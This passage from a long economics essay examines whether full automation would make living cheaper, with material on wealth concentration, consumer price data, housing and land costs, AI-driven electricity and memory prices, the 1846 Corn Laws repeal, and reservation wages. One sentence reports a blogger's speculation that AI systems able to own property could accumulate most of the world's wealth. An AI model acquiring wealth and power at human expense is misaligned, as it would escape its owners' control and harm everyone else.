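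Barnett and colleagues compare humanity's future with Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce. Qatari citizens have a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month and can retire early at 50. After full automation, AI systems and robots would replace the migrants. Barnett and colleagues calculate that if American GDP and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

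They also point to child labour. As machines made families richer, parents stopped sending their children to work, and societies came to see childhood as a time for school and play. The comparison is imperfect because those children lived on their parents' wages, whereas after full automation most households would have no one earning a good wage.

Barnett and colleagues think even a small amount of capital will probably pay for a comfortable life. This is doubtful for a family with the typical direct holding of $30,000, which provides $100 a month at a 4% return. Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher than 5% in a fully automated economy, and at 25% the holding would provide $625 a month. For the family to live on that, a basket that costs $3,000 a month today would have to become 79% cheaper.

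A tenfold rise in GDP also does not multiply the income from each existing share by ten. In the earlier example based on Barnett's land model, a tenfold increase in capital raised output 6.3-fold, and each unit of capital earned 37% less. Families that reinvested their dividends would have shared in the growth, but families that had to spend them would have ended up with a lower income.

The case for broad prosperity therefore rests more on transfers than on small savings. Barnett and colleagues accept that people with almost no capital could live badly or even starve, but they consider the risk small for citizens of rich democracies. Public social spending in developed countries has grown from less than 10% of GDP in the early 20th century to between 15% and 35%. They argue that the rich would have stopped this growth long ago if they controlled politics.

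That record comes from a period when governments and employers needed workers. Strikes could halt production, and states depended on workers' taxes. Voters might still demand a share of the income once nobody needs their work, but they would have less to bargain with.

### Why wealth might keep concentrating

Trammell and Patel are more concerned with how much of the world a few families will own than with whether people can live comfortably. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more and earn higher returns.

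On one view, Piketty's account of rising inequality was wrong about the past, because as rich people bought more equipment, each piece earned them less and the workers who used it earned more. Robots that need no workers would remove this limit on owners' gains.

If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for American incomes would rise from 0.42 today to about 0.75, the current figure for wealth. But poorer households' wealth is mostly in their homes, while the firms that gain most from AI belong to shareholders. Trammell and Patel estimate a Gini coefficient well above 0.9 for share ownership. The highest national Gini coefficient on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

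Rich people also have access to better investments. Private companies held 19% of American corporate capital when Trammell and Patel wrote, up from 8% in 2000, and small investors can rarely buy into them. Even modest differences in returns add up. A fortune that grows by 7% a year for 50 years ends up 2.6 times as large as one that started at the same size and grew by 5%.

In a later note, Trammell and Patel add that wages could be very high in their scenario, as long as income from capital is far higher. Their prediction of extreme inequality and the Mechanize essay's prediction of widespread comfort could therefore both come true.

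Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. For that to happen, either machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital would have to keep growing faster than labour forever. Capital would not necessarily keep outgrowing labour just because machines can easily replace people, since investors stop adding machines once the return is too low.

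Fast progress raises the return investors need, since new machines soon make old ones obsolete. Suppose savers want 5% a year on a $100,000 robot. The robot has to earn $15,000 a year if it loses 10% of its value annually, and $35,000 if it loses 30%, the rate that Trammell and Patel cite for the graphics processors used in AI. Albrecht thinks capital's share could therefore level off at 60% or 70%.

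Workers could do well in such an economy, because wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. Albrecht's argument is less reassuring if a shortage of land stops capital from growing, because landowners would then take part of the income that his basic model divides only between workers and owners of capital.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions but finds those assumptions implausible. Trammell and Patel assume that people will still own the capital and that the law will protect their property, however much they own. If AI systems could hold property and invest better than people do, they might end up with most of the wealth.

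If people stay in control, thezvi would not mind others owning galaxies, provided everyone had plenty. A very small tax on so rich an economy could achieve that. But thezvi rejects the idea that cheap goods would be enough without redistribution: "prices fall and quality rises, and then anyone without enough capital starves anyway."

Even generous transfers may not reach people in poor countries. Those countries have grown quickly by importing equipment for their underused workers, and Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end this. Natural resources would help only some of them, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's. Qatar similarly restricts most of its benefits to citizens. People in countries with few machines could have no more claim on the wealth than Qatar's migrants do, and could also lack the jobs those migrants have.

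## What automation has done to household prices and housing costs

All the hopeful arguments about automation depend on it making life cheaper. People who accept lower pay to keep their jobs need living costs to fall, and so do people who hope to live on small dividends. Automation has cut the prices of many manufactured goods, but households spend most of their money on other things.

### How much of the saving reaches buyers

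Industrial robots are easier to study than most kinds of automation because a trade body, the International Federation of Robotics, counts them. Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at work*, compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They found that robots added about 0.37 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour and lowered the prices of what the industries made.

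An industry may buy robots because its sales are already growing, so simply comparing industries by how many robots they use could mislead. Graetz and Michaels therefore estimated how much of each industry's work robots could do in principle. They identified American occupations in 1980 that matched tasks robots later performed, and calculated the share of each industry's hours worked in those occupations. They then tested whether prices rose more slowly in industries where that share was high.

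The result depends heavily on which industries the sample includes. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (*Robots at Work?*, 2021) point out that it combines car factories with schools, farms and building firms, which hardly use robots. The number of robots per million hours of work rose by 1.8 in manufacturing and mining, and by 0.03 elsewhere. Car prices and school fees differ for many reasons besides robots. When Bekhtiar and colleagues kept only manufacturing and mining, the effect on prices roughly halved and was no longer statistically significant.

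Their estimates also give a rough measure of pass-through, the share of a cost saving that reaches buyers as lower prices. If an industry gets 10% more output from the same labour and capital, and pays the same for both, each unit costs about 10% less to make. Pass-through is therefore roughly the effect on prices divided by the effect on productivity. The effects in the table are log differences between an industry that ranks lowest for adding robots and one that ranks highest.

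| | All industries | Manufacturing and mining only |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on productivity | 0.905 | 0.716 |
| Effect on prices | −0.879 | −0.496 |
| Implied pass-through | 97% | 69% |

The lower figure is more believable because it comes from comparing similar industries, but it is very imprecise. The margin of error on the price effect includes both no pass-through and complete pass-through. Bekhtiar and colleagues cite other research in which firms that use more robots also charge higher mark-ups, which would explain why buyers do not get the full benefit.

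Fourteen years of added robots could have made the average basket only a few per cent cheaper, even if firms had passed on all the savings as lower prices. Graetz and Michaels estimate that productivity across the whole economy would have been 5.1% lower in 2007 without those robots, and Bekhtiar and colleagues put the figure at 3.5%.

*Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2022) covers a wider range of machinery, including conveyors and computer-controlled machine tools. Aghion and colleagues followed French manufacturers from 1995 to 2017. To isolate the effect of the machinery, they looked at what happened to firms whose existing foreign suppliers had started to offer better or cheaper machines. For example, if a French plastics firm has always bought its machines from Germany, and German machines of that kind start to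 win customers in other European countries, the machines have probably become better or cheaper for reasons unrelated to the French firm.

For every 1% increase in automation, these firms' sales rose by just under 0.4% and their profits by 0.8% to 1.1%. Hourly wages did not change. The method was not precise enough to measure prices, so the price estimate comes from a plain correlation across industries. Producers' prices fell by 0.11% to 0.20% for every 1% increase in machinery. At that rate, an industry that doubled its machinery would charge 8% to 13% less.

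Aghion and colleagues checked the correlation against sales, which their stronger method could measure. If buyers switch towards whatever gets cheaper, then

% change in price = − % change in sales / (σ − 1)

where σ measures how readily they switch between French and foreign versions of a product. Industry sales rose by about 0.8% for every 1% of automation, and other research puts σ between 4.2 and 7.5. Prices must then have fallen by 0.12% to 0.25%, close to the correlation. The agreement is reassuring, though it assumes that lower prices explain all the extra sales. An earlier version of the study, *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?*, had put the fall in prices at only 0.05%, against a 0.78% rise in profits.

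Japanese evidence also suggests that robots lower prices, but less directly. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2020), in *Robots and Employment*, found that when robots became 1% cheaper, manufacturers bought 1.5% more of them and increased both output and employment. They infer from the extra output that manufacturers cut their prices.

All of these studies measure producer prices, but shop prices also include transport and retail costs. If the factory price is half the shop price, a 10% cut at the factory saves the shopper 5%.

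### Which American prices have fallen

Official price records cover everything households buy, but they don't separate automation from other causes. The table combines price changes since 2000 from Visual Capitalist's *Charted* (2026) with the fall in television prices since 1997 from Our World in Data's *Explore updated data on how consumer prices have changed* (2026). Both use the government's consumer price index, and the rounded figures come from the index levels. The last column gives each item's weight in the index, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 7. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026).

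| | Price change, 2000 to 2025 | Share of the basket, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital services | +275% | 2.2% |
| College tuition and fees | +196% | 1.3% |
| Child care | +185% | 0.7% |
| All medical care | +129% | 8.2% |
| Shelter | roughly +115% | 35.2% |
| Food | roughly +100% | 13.4% |
| Whole basket | roughly +90% | 100% |
| Clothing | little change | 2.5% |
| Televisions | −98% (since 1997) | 0.1% |

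Prices fell where machines do most of the work and rose where people do, as Baumol's cost disease predicts. Besides automation, trade kept clothing cheap, as Americans began to import most of it from low-wage countries.

The official figures exaggerate some of these changes. When a product improves but its price stays the same, statisticians record a price cut, so a television that is 98% cheaper in the index may be a far better set that costs half as much as the old one. Better phones don't leave a household that needs only a basic one with more money for rent.

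As a product gets cheaper, further price falls also do less to lower the cost of living. Televisions now make up so little of the consumer basket that another 98% fall would lower the cost of living by only 0.1%. Their prices are falling more slowly too, by about 2% so far in 2026 compared with 25% in 2010, according to *Televisions inflation, 1950–2026* (2026).

### If only some things get cheaper

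The share of spending that goes on automated goods limits how much they can lower the cost of living:

fall in the cost of living = share of the basket that gets cheaper × fall in its price

The next table applies this to the official American basket. Each row adds something to the list of things that become 90% cheaper.

| What becomes 90% cheaper | Share of the basket | Fall in the cost of living |
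|---|---|---|
| Home electronics and phones | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| All goods except food and energy | 18.8% | 17% |
| Those goods and food | 32.3% | 29% |
| Those, and all services except shelter and energy | 57.1% | 51% |
| Everything except shelter | 64.8% | 58% |

A 90% cut in the price of every car, shirt, sofa and medicine would lower the cost of living by only 17%. Halving the cost of living would require automating work done by nurses, teachers, mechanics and waiters too. If everything except shelter were free, living would still cost 35% of what it does now.

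Rising rents can easily cancel such savings. In the year to May 2026, the price of shelter rose by 3.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That adds about 1.2% to the cost of living, more than households would save if electronics became 90% cheaper. A 48% rise in the price of shelter would cancel the saving on all goods in the second row.

The calculation assumes that people keep buying the same things. They would buy more of whatever became cheap, so they would gain somewhat more than the table shows. The calculation also uses an average household, which matches neither tenants nor homeowners. Tenants' rent makes up only 7.7% of the official basket, while another 25.9% is an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. A homeowner with a fixed mortgage pays nothing extra when that estimate rises, but rent can easily be a tenant's largest bill.

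Poorer households also spend a larger share of their money on housing. In the Bureau's Consumer Expenditure Surveys, housing, including utilities and furniture, takes about 40% of spending in the poorest fifth of households and about 30% in the richest fifth. If housing costs stayed the same and automation made everything else 90% cheaper, the cost of living would fall by 54% for the poorer group and 63% for the richer one, because the richer group spends more of its budget on things other than housing.

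### Why cheaper building may not mean cheaper homes

Robots might one day build houses cheaply, but houses also need land. In *No Price Like Home* (2017), Knoll, Schularick and Steger collected house prices for 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012. Adjusted for inflation, prices hardly changed until the middle of the 20th century and then rose strongly. Knoll and colleagues attribute about 80% of the rise since the Second World War to higher land prices.

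This figure comes from splitting the price of a house into the cost of building it and the value of the land under it. Suppose a house costs $400,000, half for construction and half for land. If robots make construction 90% cheaper, the price of the house falls 45%, to $220,000. But if buyers who can now afford more bid the land up from $200,000 to $380,000, the house costs as much as before.

When automation lowers other prices, the money households save doesn't always go into higher land prices. House prices stayed flat for decades while cities grew and incomes rose, probably because railways, and later cars, let people live on cheap land further from work. Anything else that makes distant land useful could hold house prices down in the same way.

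The 80% figure has limitations. Land price records are patchy for most countries, so Knoll and colleagues had to infer much of the land value by subtracting building costs from house prices. If a city allows few new homes, plots with building permission become expensive even when there is plenty of empty land nearby, and the figure counts this as a rise in land prices. Falling interest rates can also raise house prices without raising rents, which matter more for a tenant's cost of living.

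Trammell and Patel remark that little of an American home's value comes from scarce land. They attribute most of the value to the building and its closeness to other people. Knoll and colleagues count that closeness as land value, so the remark need not contradict this history. A plot in Montana is no substitute for one near a job. If automation left few people with jobs to commute to, some of the value of being close to them might disappear.

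Higher housing costs are income for whoever owns the homes. Rognlie finds that housing explains the whole long-term rise in capital's share of income, which fits the history of land prices. But this is limited evidence about who gained, because much of the income is rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves. If the rental value of a retired couple's home doubles, the national accounts record more income for them, but they have no more money to spend.

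Housing also can't explain much of the fall in the American labour share since 2000, because the official series leaves out the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. Rognlie's result therefore describes the second half of the 20th century better than the years since.

### What the AI build-out has done to prices

Roodman and Bye estimate that AI is getting cheaper very fast, but households buy little of it directly. A $20 subscription is less than 1% of a $3,000 monthly basket, and its price usually doesn't fall when better models arrive. Most of any saving therefore has to reach households through firms that use AI and lower their own prices.

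Building data centres has raised some prices. Yang and An (2026), in *人工智能技术红利未至，通胀冲击先行* ("The AI dividend has yet to arrive, but the inflation shock comes first"), argue that AI currently adds to inflation. American electricity prices rose by 5.9% in the year to May 2026, compared with 4.2% for consumer prices overall. Data centres compete with everyone else for limited room on the grid, and new power lines take years to build.

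Part of that rise may have been temporary. Electricity prices rose by only 4.0% in the year to June, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Fuel costs also affect electricity prices, so data centres were not the only influence.

The link to higher prices is clearer for memory chips. Yang and An report that data centres will take about 70% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2026. Chip makers serve these profitable customers first, and makers of cars, industrial equipment and consumer electronics have paid up to 50% more for ordinary memory.

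Computer prices had fallen by about two thirds since 2007, but they rose by 4.6% between December 2025 and March 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026). Phone makers face the same pressure to raise prices because phones also need memory.

For the typical household, these increases are small. Electricity makes up 2.5% of the basket, so a 5.9% rise adds about 0.15% to the cost of living. Computers and phones make up about 0.7%, so even a 30% rise in their prices would add only about 0.2%. Petrol cost 37% more in October 2026 than a year earlier, which alone added more than 1%. The war in Iran has clearly raised American living costs far more than data centres have directly.

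The indirect effects may be larger, because firms pay for electricity and computing too. Yang and An cite an estimate that computing costs added 0.18 to 0.41 percentage points to American core inflation, which excludes food and energy, between January 2022 and April 2026. The estimate comes from a model fitted to cloud-computing and electricity prices, so it is much less certain than a recorded price. Computing can add to inflation even though each AI task costs less than before, because firms use so much more AI that they need more computing in total, and the price of renting a chip depends on that total.

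### When prices might fall

People who expect AI to lower prices are often talking about a later period than people who blame it for raising them. Yang and An expect upward pressure on hardware prices to last another two or three years. Waits for grid connections have delayed 30% to 50% of planned data centres until 2028, so demand for their chips and equipment will continue.

Yang and An outline three scenarios for the next several years, based partly on work by Moody's Analytics. In the first, which they give a 40% chance, AI spreads smoothly and inflation settles slightly above central banks' targets. Inflation falls only in the second, also at 40%, in which AI earns less than investors hoped and a recession slows price rises. In the third, at 20%, AI replaces workers quickly, but a few dominant firms keep their prices high.

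Ten-year forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ widely. Yang and An cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise American productivity by at most 0.66% in total over a decade. Some investment banks expected 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points a year, which would add up to between 16% and 40%. Acemoglu's estimate is probably too low, because AI systems have become far more capable since he published it in 2024. In the Chicago Fed's simulation, which also covers ten years, faster productivity growth keeps inflation below normal.

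Yang and An's longest horizon is 20 to 40 years, the time earlier general-purpose technologies took to deliver their full benefits. Firms have to retrain staff, reorganise work and connect new systems to old ones before their costs fall. AI could spread faster than electricity did, because firms can often adopt software without rebuilding their premises. Even so, price falls in the 2040s would not help tenants who have to renew a lease next year.

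Pringle (2026), in *AI may prove disinflationary because agents can negotiate contracts and deals*, reports the economist Jeremy Siegel's view that AI agents could "ultimately" hold prices down across the economy by increasing competition between sellers. Banks, insurers and phone companies charge more to customers who don't bother to switch, and an agent could compare offers and switch for them. Siegel gives no date. He expected something similar from the internet more than 25 years ago but concedes that the results were mixed, because people still had to switch providers themselves.

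Sellers use AI too, and Yang and An warn that their pricing software can learn to keep prices high without any agreement between firms. If one shop's software matches every price cut within moments, its rivals gain no customers by cutting prices and soon stop doing it. Falling costs would then raise profits rather than lower prices.

Housing would limit even Siegel's hopeful version. An agent can find a tenant the cheapest flat on the market, but once every tenant has an agent, all the tenants bid for the same flats.

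## How wages have responded when living became cheaper

The argument that cheap living keeps people employable depends on pay falling at least part of the way with living costs, because otherwise people become no cheaper to hire. Workers are better off only if pay falls by less than prices.

Living costs rarely fall for reasons unrelated to wages, so there are few good tests of how wages respond. The best known is Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, its duties on imported grain.

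### The quarrel over cheap bread

Landowners dominated Parliament, which had tightened the duties in 1815. By the 1840s the Anti-Corn Law League, led by Richard Cobden and John Bright, was campaigning to abolish them. Many workers distrusted the League. The Chartists, who wanted votes for working men, suspected that manufacturers wanted cheap bread so they could cut wages.

The League replied that the tax on bread cost workers money, whatever they thought of their employers. "Your pockets cannot keep aloof", it told them in an 1841 tract quoted in Çelikkol's *On the Repeal of the Corn Laws, 1846*. The League's official theory was that if Britain bought more foreign grain, foreigners would buy more British manufactures, so factories would need more workers and wages would rise.

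The socialist Engels learned the cotton trade in Manchester between 1842 and 1844, among supporters of the Anti-Corn Law League. In *The Wages Theory of the Anti-Corn Law League*, he recalled that they made a different argument in private. When he pressed them, they usually explained that wages would buy more, though money wages might fall. Others openly wanted cheap bread so that they could pay less and undercut foreign competitors. Engels was a hostile witness writing almost 40 years later, but the first group's position was coherent, because workers whose pay falls by less than prices are both better off and cheaper to employ.

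Opponents of the Anti-Corn Law League attacked it for contradicting itself about food prices. One pamphlet, available on The Peel Web, contrasts the League's claim that food would become a third cheaper with a speech in which Cobden said it would be no cheaper.

Robert Peel, the Conservative prime minister who eventually repealed the Corn Laws, said in 1839 that they could not survive unless they were consistent with improving labourers' lives. According to Irwin (1989), in *Political Economy and Peel's Repeal of the Corn Laws*, the economics of the day gave him little reason to expect repeal to help labourers. Ricardo's followers favoured free trade, but they weakened the case for it by teaching that real wages always return to subsistence, which meant cheaper bread could not make workers better off for long.

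### What repeal did to wages, profits and rents

Irwin and Chepeliev (2020), in *The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel*, estimated the effects with a model of the British economy in 1841. The model has 18 sectors, which use land, labour and capital and buy from one another. They removed a 28% tariff on grain, their estimate of the average duty before repeal, and calculated how prices and incomes would adjust. The two columns differ in how easily trade and land use respond.

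| | Weaker response | Stronger response |
|---|---|---|
| Price of grain | −4.3% | −5.0% |
| Real wages | +0.8% | +1.0% |
| Real return to capital | +1.0% | +1.3% |
| Real return to land | −3.1% | −3.9% |
| Living standards, poorer 90% | +0.3% | +0.6% |
| Living standards, richest 10% | −1.4% | −1.4% |

Workers and owners of capital gained at the expense of landowners. The poorer 90% benefited twice, because they earned most of their income from work and spent most of it on food.

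The tariff cut had small effects for such a famous reform, partly because imports made up only 10% to 15% of the grain Britain consumed. Foreign suppliers also charged 6% to 9% more once Britain bought more from them, so they received part of the benefit. Food as a whole became only about 1% cheaper.

Other researchers have found larger gains. Williamson estimated that real wages rose 12% for unskilled workers and 2% for skilled ones, while O'Rourke estimated that a fall in grain prices raised real wages by 3% to 6%. Both assumed that landowners could not turn wheat fields into pasture, and this assumption makes rents fall further. Irwin and Chepeliev let land change use, and they think Williamson's simpler model exaggerates the effects.

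None of these simulations settles the dispute over whether wages fall when living costs fall. Irwin and Chepeliev's model is static, so it leaves out the population growth in Ricardo's theory. It also measures wages relative to the price of the basket, so it does not show whether money wages fell.

Actual wages are a better but imperfect test. Irwin and Chepeliev cite two historical series in which real wages rose by 2.1% and 1.6% between 1845 and 1849. Pay therefore fell by less than living costs, if it fell at all. But they do not attribute the rise to the repeal of the Corn Laws, because British industry was becoming more productive anyway.

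Wheat prices moved for other reasons too. They rose by 37% between 1845 and 1847, when the potato famine increased demand for grain, then collapsed after a commercial crisis and in 1849 were 13% lower than in 1845. Workers spent about 30% of their budgets on bread and flour, so cheaper wheat could have lowered their living costs by roughly 4% at most. If money wages and other prices had not changed, real wages would have risen by about as much. Real wages actually rose by only half that, perhaps because money wages dipped, or because bread prices fell by less than wheat prices.

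Four years is also too short to test Ricardo's theory, since a child born in 1846 would not yet have been competing for a job. Looking back in 1881, Engels wrote that wages had generally held up, and sometimes risen, in industries that prospered and had strong unions. Elsewhere, he wrote, they had fallen, often to starvation level, as in the East End of London. He gave no figures, but his account suggests that demand for workers and their bargaining power mattered more than the price of bread.

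Engels still believed that wages follow the price of necessities when nothing else changes. Where wages had not fallen as necessities became cheaper, he concluded that the workers must have been underpaid before. That explanation is hard to test because it would fit almost any outcome.

### How cheap grain differs from automation

Wheat imported from Prussia, like a machine, supplied a necessity without British farm labour. About 9% of British workers grew grain in 1841, and in the simulation their industry shrinks by 10% to 12%. Some workers had to leave the grain-growing regions, and many small farmers emigrated to the United States in the early 1850s.

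But importing grain mainly relieved a shortage of land, whereas automation relieves a shortage of labour. In Barnett's land model, with the exponents used earlier, 10% more land raises the wage by about 2%, while 10% more labour lowers it by nearly 4%. Growing the imported grain also took foreign labour, but farming needs far more land than spinning cotton does. This is why landowners lost from repeal, though they may gain from AI workers.

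Britain also had to pay for the grain with exports, which British workers made. In the simulation, total exports rise by 4% to 6%. The income from a machine, by contrast, goes to its owner, who may or may not spend it on things that people make.

The supply of machines also differs from the supply of imported grain. Each extra shipload of grain made the next one more expensive, which limited how far imports could replace British farmers, whereas manufacturers usually learn to make machines more cheaply as they make more of them.

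### What job seekers ask for

Surveys of unemployed people can show whether those with lower costs or less money accept lower pay. In *A Contribution to the Empirics of Reservation Wages*, Krueger and Mueller (2014) surveyed 6,025 people claiming unemployment benefits in New Jersey in late 2009 and early 2010, when about one worker in ten was unemployed. They asked each person weekly, for up to 24 weeks, what lowest pay he or she would accept, and collected 39,201 interviews.

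On average, job seekers wanted about as much as they had earned before. A standard model of job search predicted that they would start at about 75% of their old pay and lower their demands by about 0.22% a week. They lowered them by only 0.05% to 0.14% a week, or 2.5% to 7% a year. Krueger and Mueller suggest that many people misjudge their prospects or judge offers against their old wage.

The table shows how reservation wages varied with people's circumstances.

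| Difference in circumstances | Difference in reservation wage |
|---|---|
| Benefits 10% higher | between −1.6% and +0.7% |
| $10,000 more in severance pay | +0.9% |
| Least willing to take risks, compared with most willing | −11% |
| 25 more weeks out of work, for people over 50 with more than $10,000 in savings | −10% |
| Higher local unemployment | little or none |

People with more than $100,000 in the bank also asked for higher wages. Those who relied only on benefits did not lower the wage they asked for over time, so needing money did not reliably make people accept lower wages.

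Only 10% of those invited took part, and they had earned slightly more than the rest. However, participants who found jobs in 2010 earned on average 90% of their old pay, close to the 92% for everyone invited, so the sample may not be badly skewed. People may also accept less than they say they will. Still, their answers meant something: they were 24 percentage points more likely to accept an offer that met their stated minimum, according to the NBER's *What Determines the "Reservation Wage" of Unemployed Workers?*

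French evidence leads to a similar conclusion about benefits. People claiming unemployment benefits there must state their reservation wage, the lowest wage they would accept. Le Barbanchon, Rathelot and Roulet (2019), in *Unemployment insurance and reservation wages*, used these records and a reform that changed how long people could claim. They found no significant effect on reservation wages and ruled out an elasticity above 0.006. At that limit, doubling the length of benefits would raise reservation wages by only 0.4%.

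Neither study can isolate the effect of prices. Job seekers in New Jersey faced much the same prices throughout the survey, and the French reform changed people's income rather than prices. Trials that give people cash have the same limitation.

Job-search theory gives a reason to doubt that cheaper living by itself does much to lower reservation wages, the lowest pay job seekers will accept. Suppose a woman receives $2,000 a month in benefits, expects job offers of between $3,000 and $5,000, and holds out for $3,500. Then every price halves, while her benefits and likely offers stay the same in dollars. Her benefits now buy twice as much, but so would the wages from any job she might get. A $3,500 job still pays 75% more than her benefits, so she has no new reason to accept $3,000. If she has savings, they last twice as long, and she may hold out for more.

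Her position changes if the government cuts her benefits in line with prices, or if employers start to offer less. It also differs for someone with no other income who could not live on $3,000 at the old prices, because cheaper living makes that job possible. But for most job seekers, cheaper living may lower the pay they could live on more than the pay they will accept.

### Why pay is lower in cheap cities

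Comparing cities seems to give a much clearer answer. Pay is lower where living is cheap, and the usual explanation comes from the economists Sherwin Rosen and Jennifer Roback. In the simplest version of their model, all workers are alike and can move freely, while the supply of land in each city is fixed. Nobody stays in a city if they could live better in another, so in the long run

wage − housing cost + value of local amenities = the same in every city

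Suppose two cities have equally good amenities, such as weather and clean air. Workers in the first earn $4,000 a month and spend $1,800 on housing. Workers in the second earn $3,200 and spend $1,000, so both groups have $2,200 left. If each worker in the first city produced $500 more a month, employers there would raise pay to $4,500. More workers would move in and bid up housing to $2,300, so landowners would get the whole gain and workers would again have $2,200 left.

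Employers stay in expensive cities because workers produce more there. Moretti (2010), in *Local Labor Markets*, explains that a firm selling to the whole country would otherwise move somewhere cheaper. High productivity therefore raises both pay and rents, and cheap cities are often cheap because wages there are low.

Moretti used the 2000 census to compare average pay across American metropolitan areas for workers with the same level of education. For high school graduates, money wages were 32% higher in an area at the 90th percentile than in one at the 10th. The gap in real wages, which account for local housing costs, was 17%. For college graduates, the gap was 41% in money wages and 22% in real wages. Living costs therefore offset about half of the difference in pay.

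Living costs also affect pay comparisons between groups. *Real Wage Inequality* (Moretti, 2008) finds that college graduates earned 60% more than high school graduates in 2000, but 51% more after adjusting for local living costs, because college graduates had concentrated in expensive cities. Differences in local living costs account for about a quarter of the growth in the pay gap since 1980.

Newer data show that some people's pay follows local prices more closely than others'. Diamond and Moretti (2021), in *Where is Standard of Living the Highest?*, used the 2014 bank and card records of 5% of American households, and local prices for more than 140 kinds of product. Their estimates imply the following differences between two areas when prices are 10% lower in one of them.

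| | Spending in dollars | What households consume |
|---|---|---|
| College graduates | −10% | no change |
| High school graduates | −8% | +2% |
| No high school diploma | −6% | +4% |

College graduates in cheap places live no better than those in expensive ones, because their lower pay offsets the lower prices. People without a high school diploma keep over a third of the saving from lower prices. Their consumption is 20.9% lower in San Jose, California, the most expensive area, than in the cheapest. The figures for the least educated are the least certain, because the records leave out households without bank accounts, which make up about 7% of the population and are mostly poor.

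### Why nobody can move away from a national change

Pay and living costs stay in line across cities because people can move. If one town becomes cheaper, people arrive and compete for jobs and homes there. But if every town becomes cheaper by the same amount, nobody has a new reason to move, so this process has no effect on pay in the country as a whole. These patterns between cities therefore don't imply that pay would soon fall by 6% to 10% if living became 10% cheaper throughout a country.

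Less educated workers may keep more of the saving because they find it harder to move. Diamond and Moretti mention lack of credit, lack of information and ties to family and friends as possible reasons for this difficulty. Differences in amenities could also explain the pattern. But if difficulty moving is the cause, workers who could not move at all might keep still more, which would be encouraging for a country where everything gets cheaper at once.

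Living in a cheaper area also saves people money on different things than automation does. For low-income households, housing accounts for about 95% of the variation in living costs between areas, whereas automation has so far mostly made manufactured goods cheaper.

Automation could, however, bring in a different kind of competitor. AI workers can start work anywhere with enough compute, and firms can keep adding them as long as they are profitable. A whole country could then resemble a single town that workers keep moving into, except that AI workers need no housing and do not leave when pay drops.

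### When labour is scarce and when it is not

How far pay falls when living gets cheaper depends on the supply of workers. In the town described at the start, each extra worker wanted 20 cents more than the last, and a $6 fall in reservation wages lowered pay by $3. When almost everyone who wants a job already has one, each extra worker wants much more than the last. If the difference is $1.80, the same $6 fall lowers pay by only 60 cents, and workers keep nearly all of the saving from cheaper living. In Ricardo's long run, where the supply of workers is unlimited, employers keep the saving.

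The evidence from prosperous industries after 1846 better fits the case where labour is scarce, because employers there needed more workers. The surveys also suggest that wages would be slow to fall, since people seem slow to accept less than they used to earn. This helps the living standards of people who keep their jobs, but it weakens the argument that cheaper living will make workers much cheaper to hire.

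If firms can add machines that do the same work as people, wages can't rise above the cost of using the machines, even if few people want the job. This limit falls as the machines get cheaper. Neither Victorian Britain nor modern American cities have experienced this, so their wages are a poor guide to what would happen. The closest parallel in this history is the East End of London that Engels described, where bread was cheap but many people still earned too little to live on.

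## How taxes and transfers change the result

A government can help workers who earn too little to live on, even if it can't raise the value of what they produce. It can change what an hour of their work costs an employer, the lowest pay they will accept, or the price of the household basket. Most taxes and benefits affect more than one of these, sometimes in opposite directions.

Take the tenant whose rent stayed at $1,200 a month while everything else became 90% cheaper. This worker needs $8.63 an hour to pay for a basket that now costs $1,380. But the employer has to pay more than that because of the tax wedge, the gap between what an hour of work costs the employer and what the worker takes home. If taxes take 25% of the employer's cost, then

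cost to the employer = take-home pay / (1 − tax wedge) = $8.63 / 0.75 = about $11.50

The table shows how some policies would change these figures, assuming that shops and landlords add the full amount of any consumption tax to their prices.

| Policy | Basket, per month | Take-home pay needed to live, per hour | Cost to the employer, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% tax wedge | $1,380 | $8.63 | $11.50 |
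| No taxes on work | $1,380 | $8.63 | $8.63 |
| 33% consumption tax instead | $1,840 | $11.50 | $11.50 |
| 33% consumption tax instead, rent exempt | $1,440 | $9.00 | $9.00 |
| 25% tax wedge, $500 a month in cash | $1,380 | $5.50 | $7.33 |
| 25% tax wedge, $1,140 a month in cash | $1,380 | $1.50 | $2.00 |

Abolishing taxes on work would save this worker's job only if the machine costs between $8.63 and $11.50 an hour. At $10, for example, the employer chooses the machine because of the tax, even though the worker would have done the job for less. At $2, the machine would be cheaper than the worker even without the tax.

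That period could be very short. If the machine's cost fell by a factor of 13 each year, the average rate Roodman and Bye estimate for AI benchmarks, it would drop from $11.50 to $8.63 in about six weeks. Robots probably get cheaper much more slowly, so labour taxes may matter for longer to bricklayers than to bookkeepers.

### Taxing people more than machines

The United States taxes labour much more heavily than the equipment that can replace it. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates the effective tax rate on labour at 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

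About half of that decline came from more generous rules on depreciation, which let firms deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profits sooner. A firm that buys a $100,000 machine and pays 21% tax saves $21,000 if it can deduct the full price immediately. If it has to spread the deduction over five years, it saves the same total, but at 7% interest those savings are worth only about $17,200 on the day it buys the machine. Hiring a person brings no similar advantage, because the firm deducts wages as it pays them and the worker owes tax on the income.

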